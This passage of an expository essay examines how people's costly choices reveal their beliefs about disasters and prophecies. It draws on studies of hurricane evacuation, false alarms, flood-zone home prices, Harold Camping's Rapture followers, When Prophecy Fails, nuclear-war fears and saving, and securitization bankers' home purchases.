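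Some people believe the warning but can't leave. *Human mobility under disasters*, a review of research on how people move in a crisis, notes that poor households often have no car or no money for a quick departure. Gellman and colleagues found that richer and better-educated communities responded most strongly to mandatory orders. Whitehead's respondents were less likely to leave if they had pets, which most shelters and hotels did not accept. Leaving can also be dangerous. As Hurricane Eta approached Florida in November 2020, only 16% of respondents in *Individual hurricane evacuation intentions during the COVID-19 pandemic* said they were likely or very likely to go to a safer place. Those who worried more about the consequences of catching the virus were less willing to leave.

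Even so, belief matters a great deal among people facing the same storm. In *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample*, 36% of 2,557 people on the Gulf Coast had evacuated, and those who thought their risk from surge or wind was high were more likely to have left. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions*, a survey about a hypothetical hurricane, the strongest predictors of wanting to leave were thinking that one could get hurt at home and thinking that leaving would prevent it. A person who expects to be stuck in traffic when the storm arrives therefore has less reason to go, even if she is frightened.

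Whether people evacuate depends heavily on whether they think a warning applies to them, as two hurricanes that struck Florida in 2024 show. Helene came ashore on 26 September and then flooded the inland South, killing an estimated 219 people. Milton followed on 9 October and killed about 32. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* describes phone data in which travel out of the affected region rose by 29% in the days before Milton but by only 5% before Helene, although officials had issued emergency declarations and evacuation orders for both. Most of Helene's victims died in counties with little history of hurricanes.

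The Columbia researchers suggest that people on the coast are used to evacuating, while people inland tend to think they are protected. Phone data can't confirm this because they record only movement, and the researchers also point out that inland areas are poorer and have worse transport links. If they are right about what inland people thought, the chain broke at the second step, because people heard that a hurricane was coming but didn't believe it could drown them hundreds of miles from the sea.

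Milton also shows how hard it is to judge compliance from population data. By the evening of 8 October, a day before landfall, the population of Zone A, the area at greatest risk, was 25% below normal. CrisisReady (2024) treats this as high compliance, but three quarters of the usual number of people were still there. Some of the others may have been gone since Helene. Direct Relief's *As Hurricane Milton Closes In, Population Data Show Slow Evacuations* (2024) described long-term displacement from Helene and noted that power and phone outages made the numbers harder to interpret.

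### What a family should do

The threshold rule from the discussion of saving and planning (act if the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided) gives a benchmark for evacuation. Suppose a family of four lives close to the shore, and leaving would cost 1,500 dollars in petrol, hotel rooms and lost wages. To compare this with the danger, the family needs to put a price on a small risk of death. Gellman and colleagues value a life at 11.2 million dollars, which means that a person would pay 1,120 dollars to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

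If the surge floods their street, suppose each of them has a 1 in 200 chance of dying by staying, and no chance if they leave. The loss that leaving avoids is then

4 × (1/200) × 11.2 million = 224,000 dollars

and the threshold is 1,500 / 224,000, or about 0.7%. They should go even if the street will almost certainly stay dry. If they can stay with relatives and the trip costs 200 dollars, the threshold falls below 0.1%. (Most people do have somewhere cheaper to go. Of those who left for Bonnie, about 70% stayed with friends or family and only 16% in a hotel or motel.)

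A second family lives inland on high ground, in a solid house. Even if the hurricane passes over them, each has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Leaving would reduce their expected loss by only 448 dollars, which is less than the cost of leaving, so they should stay even if they are certain that the storm is coming. Someone who saw the first family drive off and the second put up its shutters might think they disagreed about the forecast, although both may fully believe it.

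If the family by the shore thinks a flood would kill one person in 200, staying would suggest that they put the chance of a flood below 0.7%. If they think it would kill one person in 2,000, the threshold rises to 6.7%, and staying is consistent with believing there is a 5% chance of a flood. They may also not have 1,500 dollars to spend, in which case staying is very weak evidence of what they believe. This is why officials in some places open shelters or send buses to make leaving cheaper, as well as raising the alarm.

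### False alarms

Many evacuations turn out to be unnecessary because officials have to order them before forecasters know exactly where a hurricane will land. Emergency managers worry that people who have evacuated once unnecessarily will ignore the next order.

How much people should discount evacuation orders after a false alarm depends on what they first thought an order meant. Suppose a woman thinks an order is equally likely to signal a 50% or a 10% chance of serious flooding, which averages to 30%. After one false alarm her estimate should fall to 24%, after two to 19% and after three to 16%. If she would leave for any risk above 0.7%, she should still leave every time. If she would leave only for a risk above 20%, two false alarms are enough to keep her at home. False alarms do less damage to trust in a forecast that gives a probability, because someone who hears "30%" already expects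 that the flood probably won't happen.

Most research on hurricanes finds that false alarms have little effect on whether people evacuate. In 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, both of which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998) found that these false alarms had little influence on whether people left. Five studies looked at people who had evacuated from a storm that then missed them. Four found these people less likely to leave the next time, but the effects were small, and the pooled correlation of −0.06 could be due to chance. In Whitehead's sample, 34% evacuated for Floyd only weeks after Dennis had stalled offshore and then weakened, but Floyd was a much stronger storm, so a weaker response might have been hard to spot.

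Tornado warnings give the best evidence on the other side. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different rates of false alarms. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people than otherwise expected. In a survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015), people in counties with more false alarms were also less likely to take shelter after a warning, although they had a poor idea of their county's rate. People who don't know the rate can't be doing the arithmetic above, and may just have picked up a local habit of looking outside before they take shelter.

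Hurricanes and tornadoes may differ mainly in how often people are warned. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false, and a household in the Midwest may hear dozens of them. A household on the coast gets an evacuation order every few years and usually sees some wind and rain even when the eye of the storm misses. Laboratory evidence falls between the two. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. False alarms lowered their trust in the forecast and their willingness to follow it, but only modestly. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

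A disaster that does arrive has a much clearer effect. CTV News' *Florida regions evacuated for Hurricane Milton after wake-up call from devastating Helene* reports that rescuers in Punta Gorda, Florida, pulled 121 people from the floodwater after Helene but had to save only three after Milton. The mayor said that people had listened this time. Officials had also toured the mobile home parks with megaphones, so the memory of Helene probably doesn't fully explain the drop in rescues.

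### Two dates with no science behind them

People also respond to forecasts that experts reject. Iben Browning, an American business consultant who studied the climate, had no training in earthquake science. He forecast a 50% chance of a major earthquake around 3 December 1990 in the New Madrid zone, a fault system centred on south-eastern Missouri, reasoning that the pull of the sun and moon would be unusually strong. In October 1990, a panel of seismologists reviewed the forecast and found no basis for it, but newspapers and television had already spread the date across the Midwest. Shops in some towns sold out of emergency supplies, insurers sold a lot of earthquake cover, and many schools closed for a day or two. Reporters gathered in the town of New Madrid, but no major earthquake occurred.

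John Farley and colleagues surveyed people in the St Louis area before and after the date Browning had forecast for an earthquake (*Earthquake Hysteria, Before and After*, 1993). Many had taken the forecast at least somewhat seriously, but fewer changed their plans for the day than had expected to. This fits the threshold rule for people who thought Browning was probably wrong. If 40 dollars' worth of water, torches and batteries would be worth 2,000 dollars to a family cut off for several days, it makes sense to buy them once the risk reaches 2%. Moving the family to another state for a week costs far more, so it takes a much stronger belief to justify.

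The supplies are also poor evidence that anyone believed in the date. Scientists agreed that the New Madrid zone could produce a destructive earthquake, as it had in 1811 and 1812, so a torch or an insurance policy would be useful in any year. The forecast may have reminded many people of a real danger they had put off thinking about. Keeping a child home on 3 December is better evidence, because it helps only if the earthquake comes that day. But parents had no choice if the school had closed, and a head teacher who expected half the pupils to be absent could close the school without believing the forecast.

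A Japanese comic had a similar effect in 2025. Ryo Tatsuki's *The Future I Saw*, a manga based on the artist's dreams, became famous after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 because the cover of its 1999 edition had mentioned a great disaster in that month. A new edition in 2021 included a warning of a worse disaster in July 2025, and social media users settled on 5 July. The head of Japan's weather agency called the prediction a hoax and said that nobody can forecast the date, place and size of an earthquake. Tatsuki asked people to listen to experts.

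Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that bookings from Hong Kong to Japan were down by about half from a year earlier, and by as much as 83% for the days around the predicted date, 5 July. Two Hong Kong airlines cut flights to smaller Japanese cities. Japan's national tourism organisation counted 176,000 visitors from Hong Kong in July, 37% fewer than a year earlier, while the total from all countries rose by 4%. No disaster occurred on 5 July. On 30 July a very large earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula set off tsunami warnings along Japan's Pacific coast, but the waves there were small.

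The third of Hong Kong's travellers who avoided Japan did not necessarily believe the comic book, because a holidaymaker could go to Seoul or Bangkok instead and lose very little. Suppose the trip to Japan was worth 100 dollars more to her than the alternative, and being caught in a major earthquake would be as bad as losing 20,000 dollars. She would then switch if she thought there was more than a 0.5% chance, or one in two hundred, that the predicted date was right. If the other trip was just as good, she might have switched at an even lower probability because her mother was worried. The airlines cut flights because they expected empty seats, not an earthquake.

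Such beliefs change behaviour much less when people have no easy alternative. Tens of millions of people in Japan had heard about earthquakes all their lives and could not move abroad for a month because of a comic's prediction. People in Hong Kong could act on the rumour far more easily, which explains why it could empty planes there while people in Tokyo went to work as usual, even if both populations were equally credulous.

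### Living with a slow risk

The US government maps the areas where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, or about 9.6% over ten years. These maps are a permanent warning, so someone buying a house there has plenty of time to consider the risk. Her choice should reflect her beliefs better than a decision made in the last hours before a storm.

Bakkensen and Barrage (2017), in *Flood Risk Belief Heterogeneity and Coastal Home Price Dynamics*, surveyed residents door to door in coastal towns in Rhode Island. In high-risk flood zones, 40% of residents said they were "not at all" worried about a flood in the next ten years. Their worry averaged 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 10, while neighbours outside the zones, asked how they would feel if they lived on the coast, averaged 5.62. Coastal residents put the chance of a flood at their own home within ten years at 21% on average, while a model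 based on land height and past storms gave 37%. If the yearly risk stays the same, these figures imply a 51% and a 75% chance, respectively, of at least one flood during a thirty-year mortgage.

Bakkensen and Barrage checked several other reasons why people in flood zones might be calm. These residents did not expect smaller uninsured losses than people elsewhere. Excluding owners of second homes did not change the results, and the calmest residents had, if anything, done less to protect their houses. Only about one in eight of the households that interviewers approached took part. People tired of hearing about floods may have been more likely to refuse, so the true level of worry could be even lower.

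On this evidence, coastal residents take their beliefs about flooding into account. People who worry less about floods, or love living by the water more, are the ones who buy houses there. The disconnect comes earlier, when owners' estimates of their own risk differ from the official map. Coastal residents who were very worried were more likely to plan to sell within five years, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant and they may not follow through.

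Living through a flood changes people's beliefs even where flood maps do not. People who had been through a flood at home were more worried about the next one. Bakkensen and Barrage also cite studies in which houses that were at risk but escaped damage typically lost between 5% and 20% of their value after a flood, a drop that repair costs can't explain. Prices usually recover within four to ten years. Purchases of flood insurance also rise after a flood and then fall back, as though the flood's effect on beliefs had faded, while the risk stays about the same or grows as the sea rises.

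The least worried buyers set the price of coastal houses, which makes them expensive for everyone. Bakkensen and Barrage estimate that prices in the part of Rhode Island they studied were about 13% higher than they would be if all buyers understood the risk. In the published version, *Going Underwater* (2022), the range is 6% to 13%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Residents thought a flood would destroy about a fifth of a house's value. For a 400,000-dollar house, that means an expected loss of about 1,900 dollars a year at the flood risk owners believed in, and about 3,700 dollars at the model's risk. A buyer who discounts the future at 5% a year should therefore pay about 36,000 dollars less, or 9% of the price, after learning the model's figure.

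A person can buy a house by the sea while fully accepting the official flood risk. They can live there for a few years and then sell to someone who doesn't accept it, at a price that hardly reflects the danger. In Bakkensen and Barrage's model, such owners would be among the losers if the government made everyone in a flood zone buy insurance at its true cost, because optimists would stop overpaying for houses. Their purchase shows only that they expect to find a less worried buyer before the house floods.

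## When people expect the world to end

Many of the travellers who avoided Japan in July 2025 probably thought the comic's prediction would not come true, but Harold Camping's followers were certain of his. Camping, an 89-year-old retired civil engineer, ran Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States. He predicted that on 21 May 2011 great earthquakes would begin and God would carry true believers up to heaven, an event known as the Rapture. Everyone else would suffer for 153 days, until God destroyed the universe on 21 October.

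Camping had worked out the date from the Bible. He placed Noah's flood in 4990 BC and read God's warning of rain in seven days as a second prophecy, with each day standing for a thousand years, which gave 2011. He took the day from other passages. He had once suggested September 1994, but this time he allowed no doubt. "There is no Plan B," he told a reporter who asked him about 22 May for KUNC's public radio report *Is The End Nigh?* (2011).

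### $5 now or $500 later

Ramsey's method of measuring belief is hard to apply to the end of the world because nobody could spend a prize that arrives afterwards. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) uses this fact to test belief. If Camping was right, money would be worthless after 21 May, both to people in heaven and to people left on a ruined earth, so someone who believed him should prefer a small sum before that date to any sum after it.

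On two Sundays in May, the researchers set up a table outside a hall in Alameda, California, where Camping led a Bible study. As people left, the researchers offered them $5 in cash to take a survey. For comparison, they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return and judge the world, but they believe nobody can know the date.

Participants looked at a picture of 50 balls, each marked with a sum between $1 and $500, and circled every sum, if any, that they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. A researcher then tossed one coin for some participants and four for others, and drew a ball at random only if every coin landed heads. If the participant had circled the sum on that ball, they received a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, they received a $5 cheque that they could cash at once.

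This procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly, because their answers affect which payment they get but not the size of either payment. Suppose a woman would wait four weeks for $7 or more. If she says she would wait only for $50 or more, and the ball shows $30, she gets $5 immediately when she would have preferred $30 in four weeks. If she says she would wait for $6, she may get $6 in four weeks when she would have preferred $5 immediately.

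The 29 Adventists behaved like participants in ordinary studies of patience. The median smallest sum they would wait for was $7. Of the 23 Family Radio members, 22 would not wait even for $500, and the other would wait for $200 or more.

Augenblick and colleagues turned these choices into probabilities by assuming that the Family Radio members were as patient as the Adventists. On that assumption, $5 now and $7 in four weeks are worth the same to someone who expects life to go on. A person who prefers $5 now to $500 in four weeks must therefore see less than a 7/500, or 1.4%, chance of being able to spend the $500, so her revealed belief in the Rapture is at least 98.6%. For the member who would wait for $200, the same calculation gives 96.5%. The vast majority of members also told the researchers that they were certain, so their stated and revealed beliefs agreed. They made their choices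 privately, so they were probably not just trying to impress their friends.

The sample was very small, and the participants had come to hear Camping in person, so they may have been more committed than most of his radio audience. In both groups, about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. Some refused because the task seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that these people were stricter Christians than those who took part. If so, their absence would not have inflated the result.

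The small stakes are a bigger problem. A participant who accepted every sum above $5 would receive $79 on average if the researcher drew a ball. A secret doubter who refused to wait therefore gave up about $37 on average if her payment depended on one coin, and less than $5 if it depended on four. That is little money to give up to stay loyal to one's faith, especially as the followers KUNC interviewed thought it offended God even to consider that the date might pass uneventfully. Rules protecting research participants prevented the team from offering sums such as $5,000 or $500,000. The experiment shows that the members did more than profess their belief, but it can't show how much money would have made them reconsider.

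### Belief as a wager

Augenblick and colleagues used coins with different odds to test whether people hold such beliefs partly because they benefit from holding them. Their model adapts Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God, since a believer gains heaven if God exists and loses little if he does not. In the model, as in Camping's teaching, only complete faith earns heaven. A person starts with a view of how likely the Rapture is and chooses whether to keep it or adopt complete belief. If she adopts complete belief, she must act on it and save nothing.

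Suppose she has $100 to divide between spending before the date and spending after it, and she values spending in proportion to its square root. Suppose heaven is worth as much to her as spending the whole $100 at once. She does best to adopt complete belief if she would otherwise put the chance of the Rapture at 25% or more. If heaven is worth ten times as much, a 4% chance is enough. Nobody gains by moving from 4% to 50%, because partial belief brings no reward, so the model predicts that people will be either certain or unmoved. Most answers in both groups were at one extreme or the other.

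On this account, a person's behaviour shows the belief she has adopted, which may be far from what she would conclude if she weighed the evidence without hoping for a reward. Similarly, in the model of Huntington disease, untested people choose to believe that they are healthy, but they do so to make waiting more pleasant rather than to earn salvation.

The evidence for the wager itself is weak. If people weigh the costs of believing, more of them should have agreed to wait when refusing was likely to cost them $37 than when it was likely to cost $5. But the two groups of Family Radio members answered alike. Perhaps all of them were too committed for such sums to matter, or perhaps they believed Camping simply because they trusted him.

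### Expecting the end, but not this month

On average, the Adventists put the chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime at about 40%, but they were willing to wait four weeks for an extra $2.

This is not a contradiction. Most participants were middle-aged, so suppose they had forty years left. A 40% chance over forty years is a hazard of about 1.3% a year, using the conversion given earlier, or about 0.1% for any four weeks. Someone who would otherwise wait for $7 should ask for $7.01. Even if an Adventist expected the whole 40% to fall within the next ten years, the chance in any four weeks would be about 0.4%, and she should ask for $7.03.

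A belief that the world will end at a distant or unknown date should affect pension saving more than choices about next month, but the effect on saving is still modest. If the chance of Judgment Day is 1.3% a year, someone twenty years from retirement has about a 77% chance of retiring before it comes. The planner from the pension example would then save 44% of her income instead of 50%. An Adventist who pays into a pension and a Family Radio member who empties hers may therefore both be acting on their beliefs, although both would tell an interviewer that the world is going to end.

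### Jobs and savings

Several Family Radio members told Augenblick and colleagues, in conversation or in a questionnaire after the money decision, that they were making material decisions because of the predicted date. These are self-reports from a group of 23, and most of the detail about how believers lived comes from journalists.

Adrienne Martinez, 27, had planned to go to medical school. She and her husband Joel told KUNC that they had left their jobs in New York a year earlier to spend their remaining time with their young daughter. They had moved to a rented house in Orlando, Florida, where they handed out tracts and lived on their savings. They had budgeted so that "on May 21, we won't have anything left", although their second child was due in June.

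The Martinezes' plan fits the life-cycle rule for someone who is certain of the date, and it is stronger evidence of certainty than refusing $500. Members who refused every sum in the experiment could have believed there was at most a 1.4% chance that the world would carry on. On the pension arithmetic, a planner who believed that should still keep about 1.4% of her money, or almost 11% if she strongly prefers a steady standard of living. The Martinezes meant to keep nothing. They may have expected relatives or the state to help if they were wrong, but they did not talk as if they had considered being wrong.

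Brian Haubert, a 33-year-old actuary, said that he no longer thought about retirement or worried about losing his job. His work involved calculating risks, and he was sure that he had checked Camping's calculations. Unlike the Martinezes, he seems to have made only sacrifices that he could reverse within a few weeks.

MPR News' *Apocalypse redux* (2011) reported that some followers had left their jobs, or had donated retirement savings or college funds towards billboards and a fleet of camper vans carrying the message. Someone who expects money to become worthless has good reason to spend it on saving other people first. Kevin Brown, a business owner who handed out pamphlets with Haubert, believed that God would hold him responsible for the deaths of people he had failed to warn. His wife and children did not share his beliefs.

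Nobody counted how many followers made such sacrifices. Reporters look for the family that has spent everything rather than the listener who agrees with Camping but still goes to work on Monday. Their accounts show that some people acted fully on the belief, but not what share of believers did.

Family Radio also spent heavily. Its longtime producer, who did not believe in the date, told the Los Angeles Times (*Harold Camping is at the heart of a mediapocalypse*) that $100 million was a conservative estimate of what Camping had spent on publicity. The network gave its headquarters staff, many of them non-believers, a paid day off the day before the predicted Rapture. According to WORLD's *Failed apocalypse predictions threaten end for California radio network*, the network's net assets fell from $135 million to $29.2 million in the four years to the end of 2011. A network sure of the date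 would have had no use for the remaining $29 million, but it needed its stations to broadcast until the last day.

### What happened after 21 May

When the day passed quietly, Camping said he was bewildered. Two days later he announced that God had carried out an invisible spiritual judgment and that the world would still end on 21 October. When a reporter asked whether he would return followers' savings, he said he was not responsible, according to KPBS (2011). A Family Radio board member hoped the network would repay people but could not promise it.

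Augenblick and colleagues had promised participants anonymity and could not contact them again, so they analysed 1,538 messages that believers posted on an internet forum in the month before and the month after the date. Within hours of the failure, members were proposing small corrections. The forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that he had forgotten daylight saving time. Members stopped proposing new dates once Camping gave his own explanation. People who had lost their faith had little reason to keep posting, so the forum probably makes the group look more stubborn than it was.

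The idea that believers cling harder to a prophecy after it fails comes mainly from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. They reported that when no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity then began to seek it.

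Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has given up his job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false, and he can ease the discomfort by persuading others that it was true. If the theory is right, beliefs are harder to infer from actions, because a sacrifice can strengthen the belief that led to it. Someone may sound more certain after selling his house than he was when he decided to sell.

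Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes and concluded that its central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had sought recruits well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, had sent out announcements of the flood, and a magazine had published them. The notes describe him working hard to convince five teenage visitors that they were among the few the saucers would save.

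The researchers also influenced the events they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged them. On the night the saucers failed to come, he criticised Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out and begged Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead, who had lost his job at a university health centre over his beliefs, replied that he had cut every bridge and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and declared that his faith had returned, and Martin then wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Laughead was answering a researcher who had asked him for reassurance, so his remark is weaker evidence of dissonance than it seems.

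Martin's group soon dissolved. She told the editor of a flying saucer magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a spaceship to pick her up. Kelly found no defence of the failed prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled. He also lists earlier studies that found no surge in recruiting after a failed date, including one of a Pentecostal group in 1962 and two of the Jehovah's Witnesses. He argues that scholars have overestimated how often movements survive a failure, because groups that collapse leave less behind to study.

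Kelly's evidence about recruiting before the flood is strong, since it comes from the psychologists' own files. His claim that belief died at once is less well supported. Martin may have played down her expectations to avoid more ridicule, and his sources agree that the group kept its faith for at least a few days. The Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. Legal trouble also helped scatter the group, since Martin feared being sent to a mental hospital. Some movements do outlast a failed prediction. The Adventists, for example, descend from the followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return in the 1840s.

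Failed prophecies therefore offer little evidence that sacrifice generally strengthens belief. They do show that a person can revise the details of a prophecy many times while keeping the central belief, so waiting for a predicted date to pass may reveal less than expected about whether the person was sincere.

### Fear of nuclear war

Far more people have feared nuclear war than have believed a prophecy that the world would end on a particular date. Those who feared war had no date for it, and most thought it possible rather than certain. Economists have looked for effects of this fear on how much people save.

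Expecting a war gives people a stronger reason to spend now than expecting only their own death. A dying parent might still save for their children, but a war could also kill the children or destroy the bank that holds the money.

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) hypothesized that a greater threat of war shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to put off spending. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving in the United States since the Second World War. In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, he then compared 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984, using Gallup surveys that asked people how likely they thought a world war was. After allowing for other influences on saving, he found that a 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought war likely was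 associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

That effect is too large to take literally. If the 10 percent means ten more people in every hundred, and only those ten changed their behaviour, each would have to cut saving by 41% of the average income. In the pension example, a planner who goes from being sure of reaching retirement to having an even chance cuts saving by only 17 points. Investors who expect a change in stock returns usually respond much less than the benchmark, so it would be strange if people who expect a war responded much more.

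A worried country may save less for other reasons, such as inflation, generous state pensions or a general loss of confidence in the future. With only 20 countries, it is hard to rule all of these out. The survey may also reflect a wider mood. If people who still called war unlikely had also become more nervous, the effect would be spread over the whole population, and each household would need to cut its saving by an amount equal to only about 4% of its income.

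Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems, because people in one country face the same inflation and pension system. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, as the Cold War was ending. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. They also planned to save less, relative to what they were already saving. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

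Both kinds of study link fear of war to lower saving, which makes it more likely that the fear does reduce saving, but they can't show by how much. Both rely on stated fear, and someone with no savings may feel more anxious about everything, including war. Nobody can randomly assign fear of war the way researchers in Malawi randomly assigned information about survival, so doubts about cause and effect are likely to remain.

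Some of the people who understood nuclear weapons best found ordinary plans for the future absurd. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes running the group that calculated how much energy the first atomic bomb would release, and then watching the test. After the war it troubled him that other people lived as though nothing had changed, and he wondered why anyone would build roads and bridges meant to last a century.

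Building a bridge is a good test of whether people believe the world will end soon, because a bridge's benefits arrive over a long time. Suppose a bridge would repay its cost after 15 years of use and could stand for a hundred. If the only danger is a war that would end its usefulness, it is worth building unless the risk of war is above about 6.7% a year, which is nearly an even chance within ten years. A planner who put the risk at 2% a year could expect about 43 years of use and should build it. Anyone who thought such bridges pointless must have either thought war was very likely and close, or been expressing a mood without calculating the odds.

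Feynman's career looks much like that of a physicist who expected a long future. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 for work he did in the late 1940s. This is weak evidence against his sincerity, because he loved physics and so had a reason to do it even if he expected nobody to be left to use the results. He also said that John von Neumann, a mathematician he knew at Los Alamos, had persuaded him that he need not feel responsible for the world he lived in. If he took that advice, he could have expected a war and still seen no reason to change what he did each day.

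## What experts' private choices have revealed in other fields

Feynman is a single case, and nobody knows how he would have lived if he had not feared another war. Researchers can learn more from several hundred experts who all faced the same choice, if they can compare them with similar people who lacked the expertise. The best study of this kind concerns the American housing crash.

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell more than 30% by the end of 2011. Securitization helped drive the boom. Banks bundled mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments, which gave lenders less reason to care whether borrowers could pay. After the crash, many people concluded that the bankers who securitized mortgages had seen it coming and carried on for their bonuses. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested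 this idea by examining what the bankers did with their own homes.

### Bankers' own homes

A trader who buys bad mortgages for her bank may only want a bonus, so her decisions at work don't show what she expects to happen to house prices. Her decisions about her own home are a better guide, because it is usually a large part of her wealth and, if she expects a crash, she has reason to sell it or not buy another. Her decisions about shares in her own bank would be harder to interpret because, as Cheng and colleagues point out in a 2013 draft, selling them can look disloyal to her bosses and coworkers. American property records are also public, so researchers can see who did nothing as well as who bought and sold.

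Cheng and colleagues traced the homes of 400 people registered for the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, and many priced mortgage securities for a living. The researchers chose this level because top executives rarely wrote the emails, revealed in later lawsuits, that called the securities garbage.

Among these managers, the average income of those who took out mortgages rose during the boom, from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, and people with bigger bonuses tend to buy bigger houses whatever they expect prices to do. Cheng and colleagues therefore needed a comparison group with similar jobs and rising pay but no special knowledge of housing. They used 400 equity analysts, who study companies' shares for similar financial firms, and left out those who covered homebuilders. They added 400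 lawyers who did not specialise in property and who matched the managers in age and place of work.

The first test was whether the managers sold their homes early. The second was whether they avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one. Avoiding a purchase is easier than selling, because moving is expensive and even someone who expects a crash can't know when it will come. The table gives the number of each kind of transaction per 100 homeowners.

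| | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second homes bought or moves to a dearer home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second homes bought or moves to a dearer home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second homes bought or moves to a dearer home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

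The managers sold slightly less often than the analysts in each of the three years, and they bought more. Allowing for age and for how many people already owned several homes, managers made about 7 more purchases per 100 homeowners than analysts in 2005, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between managers and lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance. The managers' tendency to buy was strongest in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than around New York, although the comparison with analysts there rests on only 52 people.

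To check whether the managers had profited from a strategy such as buying while prices rose and selling at the peak, Cheng and colleagues compared how each person did with how they would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. All three groups would have done better by keeping their homes. The managers' trades cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did. Among the managers, those who issued mortgage securities did worse than those who invested in them.

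The managers seem to have expected their bonuses to last. If they had known the boom would end and wanted to enjoy a beach house while they could, they should have bought cautiously for their incomes. Instead, the average price they paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, much like the analysts' increase from 2.9 to 3.1. They were also more likely than the analysts to sell those homes in 2007 and 2008, mainly because managers who lost their jobs sold.

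The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the purchase price throughout the period, as the other groups did. A manager who expected a crash might instead have borrowed as much as possible, so that the lender would bear the loss.

The results are strong evidence against what Cheng and colleagues call full awareness, the idea that managers thought a large crash was likely and close. They don't rule out that managers had a milder worry. If a buyer expects the price of a second home either to rise by 10% or to fall by 30% over the next few years, and cares only about the money, she breaks even when the chance of a fall is 25%. If she would also enjoy the house, she might buy at a higher risk. So a manager who bought in 2005 could have thought there was a one in five chance of a crash.

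The study also can't show what any one manager thought. Most neither bought nor sold in a given year, which fits almost any view of house prices. A few may have foreseen everything, but an average would hide them. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, which may have included stock market bets against housing, though such bets are expensive and track the price of a particular house poorly.

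The managers may also have known that the loans they handled were bad. They were not subprime borrowers (people with weak credit records), and they could have expected many such borrowers to default without expecting house prices to fall nationwide. The trader who called a security garbage in an email and then bought a holiday home may have thought the security was bad and the home was a sound purchase. Cheng and colleagues stress that their results do not contradict the evidence that bad incentives led to careless lending.

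### Climate researchers' flights and homes

Critics often cite climate researchers' flights to conferences as proof that they don't take their own warnings seriously. Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues (2020), in *Use of aviation by climate change researchers*, surveyed 1,408 academics around the world in 2017 about how much they flew. The 219 for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work typically took about five work flights a year, compared with four for academics who did not work on the subject. Both groups took about three personal flights. The climate and sustainability experts did more fieldwork, but this explained only part of the difference. Senior academics flew more than junior ones, and people who flew a lot on holiday also flew a lot for work. How worried people were about climate change did not predict how often they flew for work.

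Flights, unlike home purchases, are a poor measure of belief because a researcher does not protect herself from climate change by staying at home. The experts flew more than their colleagues, even though they were more concerned about the impact of travel and felt more responsible for the impact of their own.

Suppose a researcher's return flight to a distant conference does 400 dollars' worth of damage through warming. If that damage is spread evenly over eight billion people, her share is about five millionths of a cent. Under the threshold rule, she would never cancel a trip if she counted only her own losses, even if she were certain that warming would be catastrophic. If she counted everyone's losses equally, she should cancel any trip worth less than 400 dollars to her and the people her work helps. Her decision therefore depends on how much she cares about strangers and how useful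 she thinks the conference is, so she could firmly believe in climate change and still reasonably go.

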